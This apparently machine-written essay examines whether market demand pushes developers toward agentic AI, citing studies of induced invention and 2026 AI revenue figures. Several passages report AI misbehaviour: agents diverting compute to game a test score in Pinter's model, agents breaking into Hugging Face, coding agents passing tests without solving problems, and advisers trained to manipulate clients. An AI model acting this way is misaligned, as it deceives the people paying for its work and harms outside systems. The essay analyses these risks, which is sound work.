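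The claim about delay rests on Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the steps that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If an AI takes 50 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to check it, dropping the check saves a sixth of the total time. If a better model drafts it in 5 minutes, dropping the check saves two thirds.

Branwen's examples include high-frequency trading and "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. Later, the human players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. Trading and chess both produce quick, unambiguous results, so it is easy to see when the person has become a liability. That would be much harder to tell in a hospital or school, so the pressure to remove people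 may be weaker there.

Branwen argues that an agent with enough training data should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act. An agent can also choose what to learn from. In a simple textbook problem, a learner that receives random examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reduce its error to ε, while one that picks its own needs on the order of log(1/ε). Reducing the error to one in a thousand therefore takes roughly a thousand random examples or roughly ten chosen ones.

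If this argument about research productivity is right, developers would build agents even for customers who only wanted answers. But a developer can let a system choose which examples to study without letting it spend a customer's money. Large language models also gained much of their ability in pre-training, without acting, although post-training now contributes more than it used to. Branwen concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

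### Flammable tables

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strategically aware planning systems. They are useful, they may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, and they may emerge even if nobody is trying to build them. He counts all three as incentives. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

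That definition suits a study of risk, but it combines demand with ease of production. Only usefulness concerns what buyers want. If fire-resistant wood became cheaper, the table maker would switch to it without any change in customers' tastes.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if autonomous, planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. He sees some reason to doubt that they are, since translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require strategic planning. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting that a machine will need some ability because humans use it for the same task.

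Even a chief executive's long-range planning could be divided among several systems. One could generate plans, another predict their effect on earnings, a third predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth split the chosen plan into smaller tasks. Together they would pursue the company's earnings, even though no single system did. People could do some of this work, though Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them as the machines get faster.

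### The case for bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agrees that buyers want results but argues that a self-directed agent with open-ended goals would add nothing they asked for. Customers pay for things like a car journey, a spacecraft design or care for a patient, and none of these requires every ability at once. A large collection of task-focused systems, some of which develop new services, could therefore do everything a general agent could.

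Drexler's services can include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. An agent that repairs a program or closes the monthly accounts would qualify, so such products could succeed under either his view or Branwen's. They differ more over large decisions. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast decisions, as in missile defence and financial trading. In strategy, speed matters less, mistakes do more harm and the goals are often unclear. American nuclear strategy, for example, allows for a very fast response, but people have planned and revised it over decades. Even when an executive is in a hurry, a system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options for the executive to choose from quickly.

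This answer is good for decisions that a board makes once a quarter, but less convincing where strategy consists of many small adjustments, such as pricing against a rival that changes its prices every hour. Some customers may also want an open-ended agent. An investor might want to get richer by any legal means, and Drexler describes systems that maximise money as a particularly difficult problem. Technology has also moved away from his picture of specialised systems. One general model can now translate, write code and hold a conversation, so a customer who buys a narrow service often gets one built on a broad system.

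Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how strongly goal-directed a commercially successful system would be. She describes a range from an ordinary thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by every available means, including upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. If the second system's instructions are slightly wrong, the results could be terrible, so buyers have a reason to choose something much less goal-directed. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

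Grace also expects limited demand for very long-term goals, because people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years. A person with good tools may do nearly as well as an agent on a large, one-off decision, when a short delay to consult the tool hardly matters. She acknowledges that her evidence about employers is anecdotal. She thinks buyers would probably choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the side effects harm other people.

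*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building powerful AI without agency. One part of this "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty. The paper describes three main uses: helping scientists, checking actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build smarter AI more safely. For agents that people build anyway, it suggests limiting their knowledge to one field, restricting their actions, or limiting how far ahead they can plan.

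The team argues from precaution and doesn't predict that buyers would prefer such a system. They describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general agents. A drug company might well pay for the scientific tool, but the checker's main customers would be companies that already used agents, so sales of the checker would grow with sales of agents. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) calls for governance and business reforms that put tool-like systems ahead of agentic ones. These reforms would be less necessary if the market already favoured tools.

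### What revenue can reward

A buyer might want a finished task, less supervision, or a system with long-run plans of its own. Revenue gives developers very different incentives to provide each of these, but people often treat them as one thing when they argue about demand for "agents."

Finished tasks are the simplest thing for buyers to pay for, because a customer can refuse to pay for accounts that don't balance. Less supervision can also save the customer money. Suppose checking a piece of work costs $20 and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs $2,000. At an error rate of 2 percent, skipping the check costs the customer $40 per job on average, so the check is worth keeping. At 0.5 percent, skipping it costs $10 on average, so the customer saves $10 per job by not checking.

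A $20,000 review of a merger that could lose $20 million is worth paying for until the error rate falls below one in a thousand. The cost of review probably tends to rise more slowly than the stakes. If so, buyers should first want unsupervised work for small, frequent tasks, which roughly matches Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy.

An airline might pay for a five-year plan to beat a competitor. Making the plan takes strategic capability, but the goal belongs to the airline. If the system also pursued a goal of its own, the airline would pay for that work and gain nothing from it. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning doesn't require independent goals, since a system can meet it by having objectives only while it works on an assigned task. His argument from usefulness therefore supports demand for planning, but gives little reason to expect demand for independent goals.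 Drexler argues that developers will tend to select against activity unrelated to the task because it wastes resources. Companionship may be a partial exception, since some customers might like a companion that seemed to have its own projects, though the appearance would probably be enough for them.

Strategic skill could also be a by-product of training for other things. Carlsmith suggests that the most efficient way to automate tasks that have little training data may be to train general planners and then adapt them. He adds that training on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to limit what a model understands about its strategic situation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. *Tools want to become agents* describes another route, in which a tool asked for the best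 plan to reach a goal might recommend its own use as an agent. This is because the best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the AI is one of those resources.

Commercial demand seems more likely to produce some parts of strategic capability than others. Practice on puzzles and office work has improved models' performance on other tasks, so a system trained to complete week-long software projects may well get better at long-range planning. But it could practice anticipating how others will respond only in work that involves people or other AI systems, such as purchasing or litigation.

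Games let a system practice with a clear score. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Business strategy is much harder to score because the result may take years to appear and may depend a lot on luck.

### Do buyers punish unwanted autonomy?

If buyers gain nothing from an AI's independent goals, they would probably avoid systems that might have them. Grace argues that untrustworthiness is a real commercial disadvantage. Even a well-behaved system is less valuable to users who can't verify that it will behave well, so people with simpler tools may keep some of the work. But customers can only penalize bad behavior they notice. If a coding agent passes every test without solving the underlying problem, the customer may pay for the work because it looks finished.

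Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices could restrain AI agents that their owners can't control. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. In the model, each firm's agent has a fixed amount of computing capacity. It uses part of this for productive work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as raising its score on a performance test. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the score. If it diverts anything, it divides the capacity so that one more unit would be worth the same in either use:

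m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for a possible economy-wide loss, ψ is the weight on the test score, and b₀ determines how quickly the benefit of further diversion declines.

If agents everywhere divert more capacity, useful AI work becomes scarcer and the next unit of it becomes more valuable. Firms also want to hire fewer workers, so wages fall, and cheaper labour makes useful AI work even more profitable. Both effects draw capacity back to productive work. With the parameters of Pinter's numerical example, and ignoring common risk, diverting half the capacity reduces output by 13 percent but raises the value of another unit of useful work by 74 percent. If wages stayed the same, the increase would still be 59 percent, so most of the restraint on diversion comes from scarcity inside the firm.

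Risk that all firms share weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that more total diversion raises the chance of an event that destroys part of everyone's output. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that AI agents can affect systems outside their own firm. In the model, this loss reduces profits but not the test score. When other agents divert more, each firm expects to keep less profit, so m falls and the score becomes relatively more attractive. If m halves, useful work has to be twice as profitable to keep the same capacity.

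As a result, the same technology and the same AI objectives can produce very different outcomes. In the numerical example, agents may divert about 3 percent of capacity or about 87 percent. Under the model's risk formula, the chance of the common loss, which destroys 99 percent of output, is 14 percent in the low case and 99 percent in the high one. In a third solution, agents divert about 35 percent of capacity, but small errors in expectations move the economy away from it.

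How much agents divert depends heavily on the weight on the test score. Below about 0.017, they divert nothing, even though their objective is misaligned. Between about 0.017 and 0.027, diversion can be low or high, and above 0.027 it can only be high. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion, "for now". These answers are weak evidence because they are guesses about a simplified economy, and the models' adverse scenarios can imply much larger losses.

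The feedback from common risk depends on the assumption that the loss does not reduce the test score. If profit and score fell by the same proportion, the feedback would disappear, though diversion could still cause the loss. The discipline works only if the agent's objective includes profit, because otherwise the agent wouldn't respond to prices.

Owners in the model also can't switch to a better-behaved AI, which is how buyers usually punish a bad product. Even if they could, a firm that bought a more obedient agent would pay the whole extra cost, while everyone would share the reduction in common risk. Buyers therefore have much more reason to reject an agent that wastes their money than one that endangers other people. Pinter finds that more checking doesn't necessarily help either. When all firms check their agents more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes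 part of the benefit. Shifting a little spending from AI capacity to checking can make people better off, but firms would have to do it together.

### Where service skills become strategic

Demand for interpersonal services might also carry risks. A tutoring system has no need to plan for power, but the skills of persuasion and negotiation that help it teach are also useful for strategy. A system that can talk a customer into a purchase might also talk an employee into giving it a password.

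Drexler explains how an advice service could come to favour manipulation. A developer can reward an AI adviser for the results its advice actually produces, or for the results it would produce if the client followed it. If one plan is worth 10 to the client and has a 30 percent chance of being accepted, and another is worth 6 and has a 90 percent chance, the worse plan scores higher on average for actual results, 5.4 against 3. Training on that measure also rewards exaggerating benefits and hiding risks. If the developer rewards a plan's value when followed, the better plan scores higher and pressuring the client adds nothing to the score. Drexler prefers this method, but he expects that competition will often favour AI systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, because harmful advice can be very appealing.

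The effect of demand for interpersonal skills therefore depends on what customers pay for. A school that paid according to what pupils still knew a year later would reward good teaching. A companion app that earns more when people stay longer rewards skill at keeping them there, and a company that buys a sales agent pays for persuasion directly.

Negotiation and selling are easier to grade than comforting someone, because a negotiation ends with a price and a sales call ends with an order or a refusal. Both also give a model practice at anticipating how another person will respond. If developers start with the interpersonal skills that are easiest to train, they may therefore start with the ones most useful for strategy.

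## What earlier technologies show about demand and invention

Economists look for natural experiments to separate the effect of demand from that of ease of invention. These are events that change what buyers want for reasons unrelated to the state of engineering. The best-known studies use a war, an oil crisis and a baby boom. Inventors usually shifted toward more profitable work, but the size of the shift depended heavily on what they already knew how to do.

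### Cotton in the American Civil War

In 1860 British mills got 77 percent of their raw cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. When the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, so the mills had to use far more Indian cotton. This cotton arrived full of dirt, and its small seeds clung to the fibre. The saw gins that Americans used to remove seeds cut the fibre up.

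Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used British patents from 1855 to 1876 to study how inventors responded when the American Civil War cut the supply of American cotton and British mills turned to Indian cotton. Three kinds of machine could make Indian cotton easier to use: gins, machines for opening the compressed fibre, and machines for combing out dirt. Before the war, they accounted for 4 to 6 percent of the patents Hanlon examined for preparing and spinning cotton. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6 percent by 1867. Patents for these machines roughly tripled relative to patents for 19 other kinds of preparing and spinning machine. Hanlon also calculated the effect for all 1,540 possible sets of three machine types, and almost none showed so large an increase.

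The new machines seem to have worked. By Hanlon's estimate, mills wasted 22 percent of their Indian cotton in 1862 but only 15.5 to 17.9 percent by 1866–68, while waste from other cotton hardly changed. Indian cotton also regained its old price relative to American cotton even though it was still much more plentiful than before the war, which shows that the market-size effect outweighed the price effect. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful, but their markets were too small to attract much invention, and they stayed relatively cheap.

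Ease of invention still affected the timing. Patents for dirt-removing machines rose first, because inventors could modify parts of existing equipment. Gins often needed a completely new design, and British firms had little experience with them, so gin patents peaked a year or two later. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, sold no gins before the war and then went through four designs in four years. The tripling may be somewhat exaggerated, since patents for Indian cotton were unusually low just before the war, perhaps because of the Indian Rebellion of 1857–58.

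Farmers began to harvest grain by machine around the middle of the nineteenth century, but machines for picking cotton took almost another century, "not for want of trying", according to Progressive Economics Forum's *What Caused the American Civil War?* (2013). One writer compared the problem to picking strawberries by machine. Cheap labour in the South may have weakened the incentive, so engineering may not explain the whole delay. Still, the enormous size of the cotton industry was not enough to produce a working picker sooner. Interpersonal AI skills could be similarly delayed, despite demand, if nobody finds a good way to train them.

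### Energy prices and existing knowledge

In 1972, Americans filed 10 applications for solar energy patents that were later granted. In 1975, after the first oil crisis, they filed 218. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study energy innovation more widely, and found that energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge both had strong effects on it. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003) estimates a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across 11 technologies, meaning that a lasting 10 percent rise in energy prices increased patenting by about 3.5 percent. More than half of the increase came within five years.

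Other studies also find that invention responds to energy prices. Ley, Stucki and Woerter examined 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that a 10 percent increase in energy prices over the previous five years was associated with 3.4 percent more green inventions. Carmakers seem to have responded more strongly. Hémous and Olsen describe a study that compared carmakers selling in countries with different fuel prices from 1978 to 2005. A 10 percent higher fuel price led to about 10 percent more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen engines and about 5 percent fewer for fossil-fuel engines.

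Energy prices alone can't explain the pattern, however. They rose until 1981, but patenting in most energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s. Popp attributes the earlier peak to diminishing returns, with each improvement becoming harder as inventors used up the best opportunities. As evidence, he shows that later inventors were less likely to cite newer energy patents than older ones, even after allowing for the number of patents that could have cited them.

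Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (1999), an early draft, is one of the few studies to measure the effects of demand and technological opportunity on invention together, and it found that opportunity had the larger effect. In an average year, changes in research productivity altered patenting by 6.8 percent, and changes in energy prices altered it by 3.4 percent. Even at the height of the energy crisis, prices added only 5.2 percent. The two-to-one ratio is imprecise because the draft's price estimates differ from the published ones and citations are a rough measure of how useful knowledge is.

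The draft also suggests why patents for new energy sources rose so quickly. Engineers may already have known how to build many of these devices but had no reason to bring them to market while oil was cheap. When prices rose, they could take designs "off the shelf". A fast response to demand may therefore depend on earlier research that had little to do with demand. If an AI company turned to coding soon after customers began paying for it, that would be consistent with demand affecting which of the abilities already within reach were developed first.

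The terms on which people buy can also affect what gets invented. Before 1990, American rules required most new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run, but no better at removing the gas, because nobody gained from exceeding 90 percent. The 1990 Clean Air Act introduced tradable pollution permits, which made further reductions valuable. Popp found that scrubber patents fell afterwards, but that the new ones improved removal. A company that pays an AI supplier for each closed support call may likewise get cheaper calls without the AI treating callers any better.

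### Medicines and who can pay

Drug research makes it possible to study the effect of market size separately from the effect of input prices. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how the market for that category would change as the American population aged. As the baby boomers reached middle age, some markets grew and others shrank, for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Approvals of new drugs followed these changes, and a 1 percent increase in a category's potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs.

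This response is less extraordinary than it sounds, because potential market here means what people would spend if each age group's habits stayed the same. Other data suggest that actual spending also rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent increase in the potential market, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to actual spending. The result generally held when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for differences in scientific opportunity, including advances in biotechnology.

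Companies must have anticipated these markets, because a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responded to changes in market size 10 to 20 years before they happened. A drug company can predict fairly well how many 60-year-olds there will be in 15 years, but an AI company has no comparable forecast of how many people will want an AI tutor.

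Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, was introduced in 1965 and covered few medicines in its early years. Acemoglu, Cutler and colleagues, in *Did Medicare Induce Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, found no shift in research toward diseases of old age after its introduction, but they also found no evidence that it had increased older people's spending on drugs. The government later added a drug benefit, called Part D. Blume-Kohout and Sood, in *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D*, found that research then increased more in classes of drug with a larger share of Medicare patients.

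Vaccine makers also responded to the prospect of profit. Acemoglu and Linn cite research by the economist Amy Finkelstein on policies that made vaccines more profitable, such as the 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all American infants against hepatitis B. Companies started more clinical trials for the diseases affected. They also cite Michael Kremer's argument that malaria has attracted too little research because the people who suffer from it can't pay much. Similarly, a long waiting list for counselling may give AI developers little reason to build counselling tools until a health service or insurer offers to pay.

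### When workers become scarce

Machines that replace workers are a closer comparison for AI than solar panels or vaccines. The Bracero programme brought Mexican workers to American farms for seasonal work until the end of 1964, when its closure excluded almost half a million of them. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compared states that had relied on these workers to different degrees. It found that wages did not rise more in the states that lost more workers. They should have if farmers had kept their old methods, but farmers had adopted methods that needed less labour and changed which crops they grew.

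The loss of workers affected invention as well as the adoption of existing machines. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) used a text search to match patents to crops. Patents increased sharply for the crops most affected by the loss of workers, especially patents related to labour-intensive tasks. Changes in farm values suggest that the new technology didn't fully make up for the missing workers and that farm owners were still worse off.

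The outcome also varied by crop. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarises a study which found that Michigan growers planted fewer pickling cucumbers in 1965 and 1966, then expanded again in 1967 as they adopted a mechanical harvester. It also reports an estimate that winter melon production fell by 23 percent and wages rose by 67 percent. A shortage of workers can therefore lead growers to mechanise, or it can leave buyers with less of the product.

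Ageing makes workers scarce more gradually. Hémous and Olsen report that Acemoglu and Restrepo found more robots, and more robotics patents, in countries that were ageing faster. These are correlations, and ageing countries differ from others in many ways. But the link with robot use was stronger in industries that relied more on middle-skilled workers, as one would expect if a shortage of those workers caused it. Ageing countries also need more carers, but a rise in overall robot use is weak evidence that inventors responded to that need.

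The largest estimate comes from a 2019 study of wages by Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Olsen and Zanella, which Hémous and Olsen include in their own review. A few large firms produce most automation technology and sell it around the world, so the team used the countries where each firm had previously taken out patents to estimate the wages its customers paid. When low-skilled workers' wages were 10 percent higher, firms produced 20 to 40 percent more automation patents, but their other machinery patents did not change significantly. Germany's Hartz reforms, which made its labour market more flexible, reduced automation patents at foreign firms that sold more to Germany, relative to other firms.

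Higher wages for skilled workers tended to reduce automation patents, probably because factories need those workers to run the machines. The high pay of software engineers could therefore encourage AI that replaces them but discourage AI that needs many of them to supervise it. Many carers are poorly paid, which weakens the incentive to replace them even where they are hard to find.

Scarce labour does not always encourage invention. German regions that received more ethnic German migrants from the collapsing Soviet Union produced fewer automation patents, which fits the other evidence that scarce labour encourages automation. But when the United States restricted immigration in the 1920s, invention fell in the cities that the quotas affected most. Hémous and Olsen suggest that studies need to distinguish between kinds of innovation. Losing immigrants may also do more than raise wages, because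 immigrants can be customers and inventors as well as workers.

The table compares the estimates. Elasticity here means the percentage change in invention for a 1 percent change in the price, wage or market.

| Evidence | What changed | Elasticity of invention | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanlon | Supply of Indian cotton | None; patents roughly tripled | Rise in the first year, peak in 1863 |
| Popp | Energy prices | 0.35 | Over half within 5 years |
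| Ley and colleagues | Energy prices | 0.34 | Prices averaged over the previous 5 years |
| Carmakers, in Hémous and Olsen | Fuel prices | About 1 for clean engines, −0.5 for dirty | — |
| Acemoglu and Linn | Actual spending on drugs | About 1 | Research starts 10–20 years ahead |
| Machinery firms, in Hémous and Olsen | Low-skilled wages | 2 to 4 | — |

The wage elasticity may be so high because the gain from automation is the difference between the cost of a worker and the cost of a machine. If a worker costs $100 a day and a machine for the same job costs $95, a 1 percent wage rise increases the saving from $5 to $6, or by 20 percent. If an AI could do the job for $1, the same wage rise would increase the saving by only about 1 percent. The machinery estimate is therefore most relevant where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person.

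### Applying the evidence to AI

Inventors in very different industries have responded to demand, so it would be surprising if AI developers didn't respond at all. How strongly they will respond is much harder to predict.

The effect of demand is harder to measure for AI because a single general model serves many markets. A better cotton gin did not improve looms, so economists can compare patents for gins with patents for looms. But when Mehta and colleagues trained a model on office tasks, it also got better at repairing software. If demand for AI coding suddenly rose, other skills would probably improve too, and comparing coding with those skills would make the effect of demand look too small. Serving many markets also changes the incentives. A model that loses track less often during long tasks can be sold to programmers, accountants and lawyers, while a new heart drug sells mainly to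 people with heart disease.

AI developers can respond to demand much faster than drug companies because they release new models every few months. This makes it more plausible that current revenue influences what they train next, but it also makes cause and effect harder to separate. Revenue from a coding model released in spring can affect plans for the autumn model, and that revenue depends on how good the spring model was. Economists could use the blockade of the Southern ports to study how demand affects invention because British cotton gin makers hadn't caused it. A comparable event for AI might be a government suddenly deciding to pay for tutoring software in every school.

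A few companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, so one chief executive's belief that coding matters most could change the direction of the whole industry. In studies of many inventors, individual enthusiasms and mistakes tend to average out. The statistical methods used in those studies would also not work well with so few companies.

Patents are also a poor record of AI research. Popp points out that inventors often prefer secrecy because a patent makes them disclose the idea, and an AI company has the same reason to hide how it grades its models. Patents can fall while research grows. In *Automation-Induced Innovation Shift*, Cong, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that American companies with more exposure to robots moved their research toward AI, spent more on it and produced slightly fewer patents.

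Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the products themselves. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study of air conditioners sold at Sears, the American department store. Between 1960 and 1980 the air conditioners became much cheaper, with little improvement in energy efficiency. They then became much more efficient between 1980 and 1990 while their cost changed little, which the study attributed to higher energy prices. Test scores could provide a similar record for AI, though mainly for skills that are easy to grade.

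## Where the money comes from

By September 2026, businesses were spending about $34 billion a year on AI for programming, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report by the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) uses the same research to put spending on AI for looking after customers at about $2.7 billion a year. Businesses spend $77.3 billion a year on all AI applications, which include finished products but not direct access to models that customers use to build their own.

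| Type of application | Spending per year | Multiple of 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 7.7 |
| Chatbots and office assistants | $25.0 billion | 3 |
| Healthcare | $3.7 billion | — |
| Customer success | $2.7 billion | 4.3 |
| IT departments | $1.6 billion | 2.3 |
| Sales | $1.4 billion | 3.6 |
| Marketing | $1.2 billion | 1.8 |
| Human resources | $0.9 billion | 2.5 |

Coding and chatbots account for 76 percent of the total. Customer success, which means supporting customers and keeping them satisfied, is small but grew slightly faster than the market as a whole. Menlo Ventures thinks spending concentrates where agents can act and then verify the results, an explanation based more on how easily work can be checked than on what buyers want.

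The estimates rest on a fairly small survey. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports that the polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American business decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. Together they controlled a little over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2 percent of the $176.8 billion that the firm estimates businesses worldwide spend each year on using AI, including direct access to models. The firm therefore had to model most of the total.

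THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) points out that all these figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so businesses had not spent $176.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. It also notes that Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, the largest seller in the market, and in OpenRouter, which supplied the data on agents' share of usage. Menlo therefore gains if other investors believe that spending on agents is growing fast.

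Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69 percent of business spending, or about $122 billion a year. Company accounts suggest this total is plausible. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, and OpenAI's business sales run at about $25 billion a year, which leaves roughly $29 billion for Google and for growth during the quarter. The accounts don't test the split between coding and customer service, which matters more here.

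Growth also depends heavily on a few big spenders. In the survey, average spending was 4.7 times the previous year's, but the median was 2.2 times. More recent billing data show a slowdown. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by American businesses that use the payments company Ramp rose 1.65 percent in October. At that pace, spending would grow about 22 percent in a year.

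### Anthropic and OpenAI

A company must file a Form S-1 before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its sales in detail. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. A November amendment to the filing added the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion.

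*Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology companies, reports that 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from usage charges and 21 percent from subscriptions. These categories don't show which capabilities customers paid for, since a usage charge can cover a coding agent or a retailer's support bot. The accounts do show that about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, for a total of $26.1 billion, or roughly $2.2 million apiece. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, at an average of about $230.

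Anthropic also compared spending by users of Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, who do and don't use its coding agent, Claude Code. Those who don't use it spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter, according to both Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, and a Chinese analysis, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. The Chinese article adds that the top 5 percent of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about twenty times as much, which would be up to $1,500 a month.

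The twentyfold gap is real, but it compares the heaviest 5 percent of Claude Code users with the average user in the other group. The summary at the top of 华尔街见闻's article omits the 5 percent limit and applies the multiple to Claude Code users in general. The heaviest users of almost any product spend far more than the average, so some of the gap would exist even if coding and office work were equally valuable.

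OpenAI's sales are more evenly divided. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, half from businesses and half from consumers, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Business revenue had doubled in a quarter, which she attributed to coding, cybersecurity and Dots, a line of agents for companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) gives total revenue of $6.7 billion for the previous quarter. If Friar was comparing quarterly sales, business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so businesses accounted for about three quarters of the growth.

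The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with boosting sales at the start of the year. Menlo Ventures estimates that the AI labs' own coding agents, mainly Claude Code and Codex, grew from $1 billion a year in 2025 to $24 billion in September 2026. Other companies' coding products grew from roughly $3.4 billion to $10 billion.

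Most of OpenAI's consumer revenue comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, which cost $8 to $500 a month in the United States. Advertising is a newer source. Its annualized revenue was $1 billion in August, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, and $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The rate before the holidays was $2 billion, so the latest figure may be a seasonal peak.

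Comparing Anthropic's reported revenue directly with OpenAI's exaggerates Anthropic's lead. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic records the whole price as revenue and treats the cloud company's share as an expense. For certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies, so the effect could be large.

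### What one user is worth

OpenAI's consumer business brings in about $25 billion a year, and ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, which is about $21 per user per year. A heavy Claude Code user at a large company may bring in $18,000 a year, about as much as 860 average ChatGPT users.

ChatGPT's average revenue per user is low because most people pay nothing. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, of whom 50 million, or 5.6 percent, were paying consumer subscribers. The heavy Claude Code user is worth as much as 75 subscribers on the $20 monthly plan, or 860 average ChatGPT users.

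A mass product can still earn a great deal. Consumers provide half of OpenAI's revenue, and that half is about as large as the $24 billion that Menlo Ventures estimates for the labs' coding agents. If OpenAI earned one more dollar a month from each weekly ChatGPT user, it would gain $14.4 billion a year, over five times what businesses spend on AI for customer success. An AI company therefore has a reason to improve conversation if it can charge for the improvement.

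Usage charges depend on how much text the model processes, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to Sacra. A conversation about a bereavement with 20 exchanges would cost 44 cents if each reply were 300 tokens long and the model reread an average of 4,000 tokens of conversation each time. A coding agent that reads 10 million tokens of code and test results and writes 100,000 would cost $42. Discounts for rereading the same text would lower both bills, but the agent would still process far more text.

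The bereaved person might have valued the conversation at much more than $42. But the developer charges by the amount of text, so at these prices it collects very little of that value. A monthly subscription charges a fixed fee instead, but someone who relies on the service every day then pays the same as someone who rarely opens it. Anthropic records the cost of computing power for its free users as a sales and marketing expense because it hopes some of them will start paying or persuade their employers to.

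Heavy usage can also make customers' gains look larger than they are. An agent that fails five times before it succeeds uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's anecdote about an unnamed client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The anecdote shows how a bill can grow without anyone deciding the work was worth the money.

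Revenue per user also leaves out the cost of serving that user, so a coding customer who pays 75 times as much as a chatbot subscriber could be much less than 75 times as profitable. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching donations. These company-wide results include the cost of training new models.

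### Customer service, teaching and company

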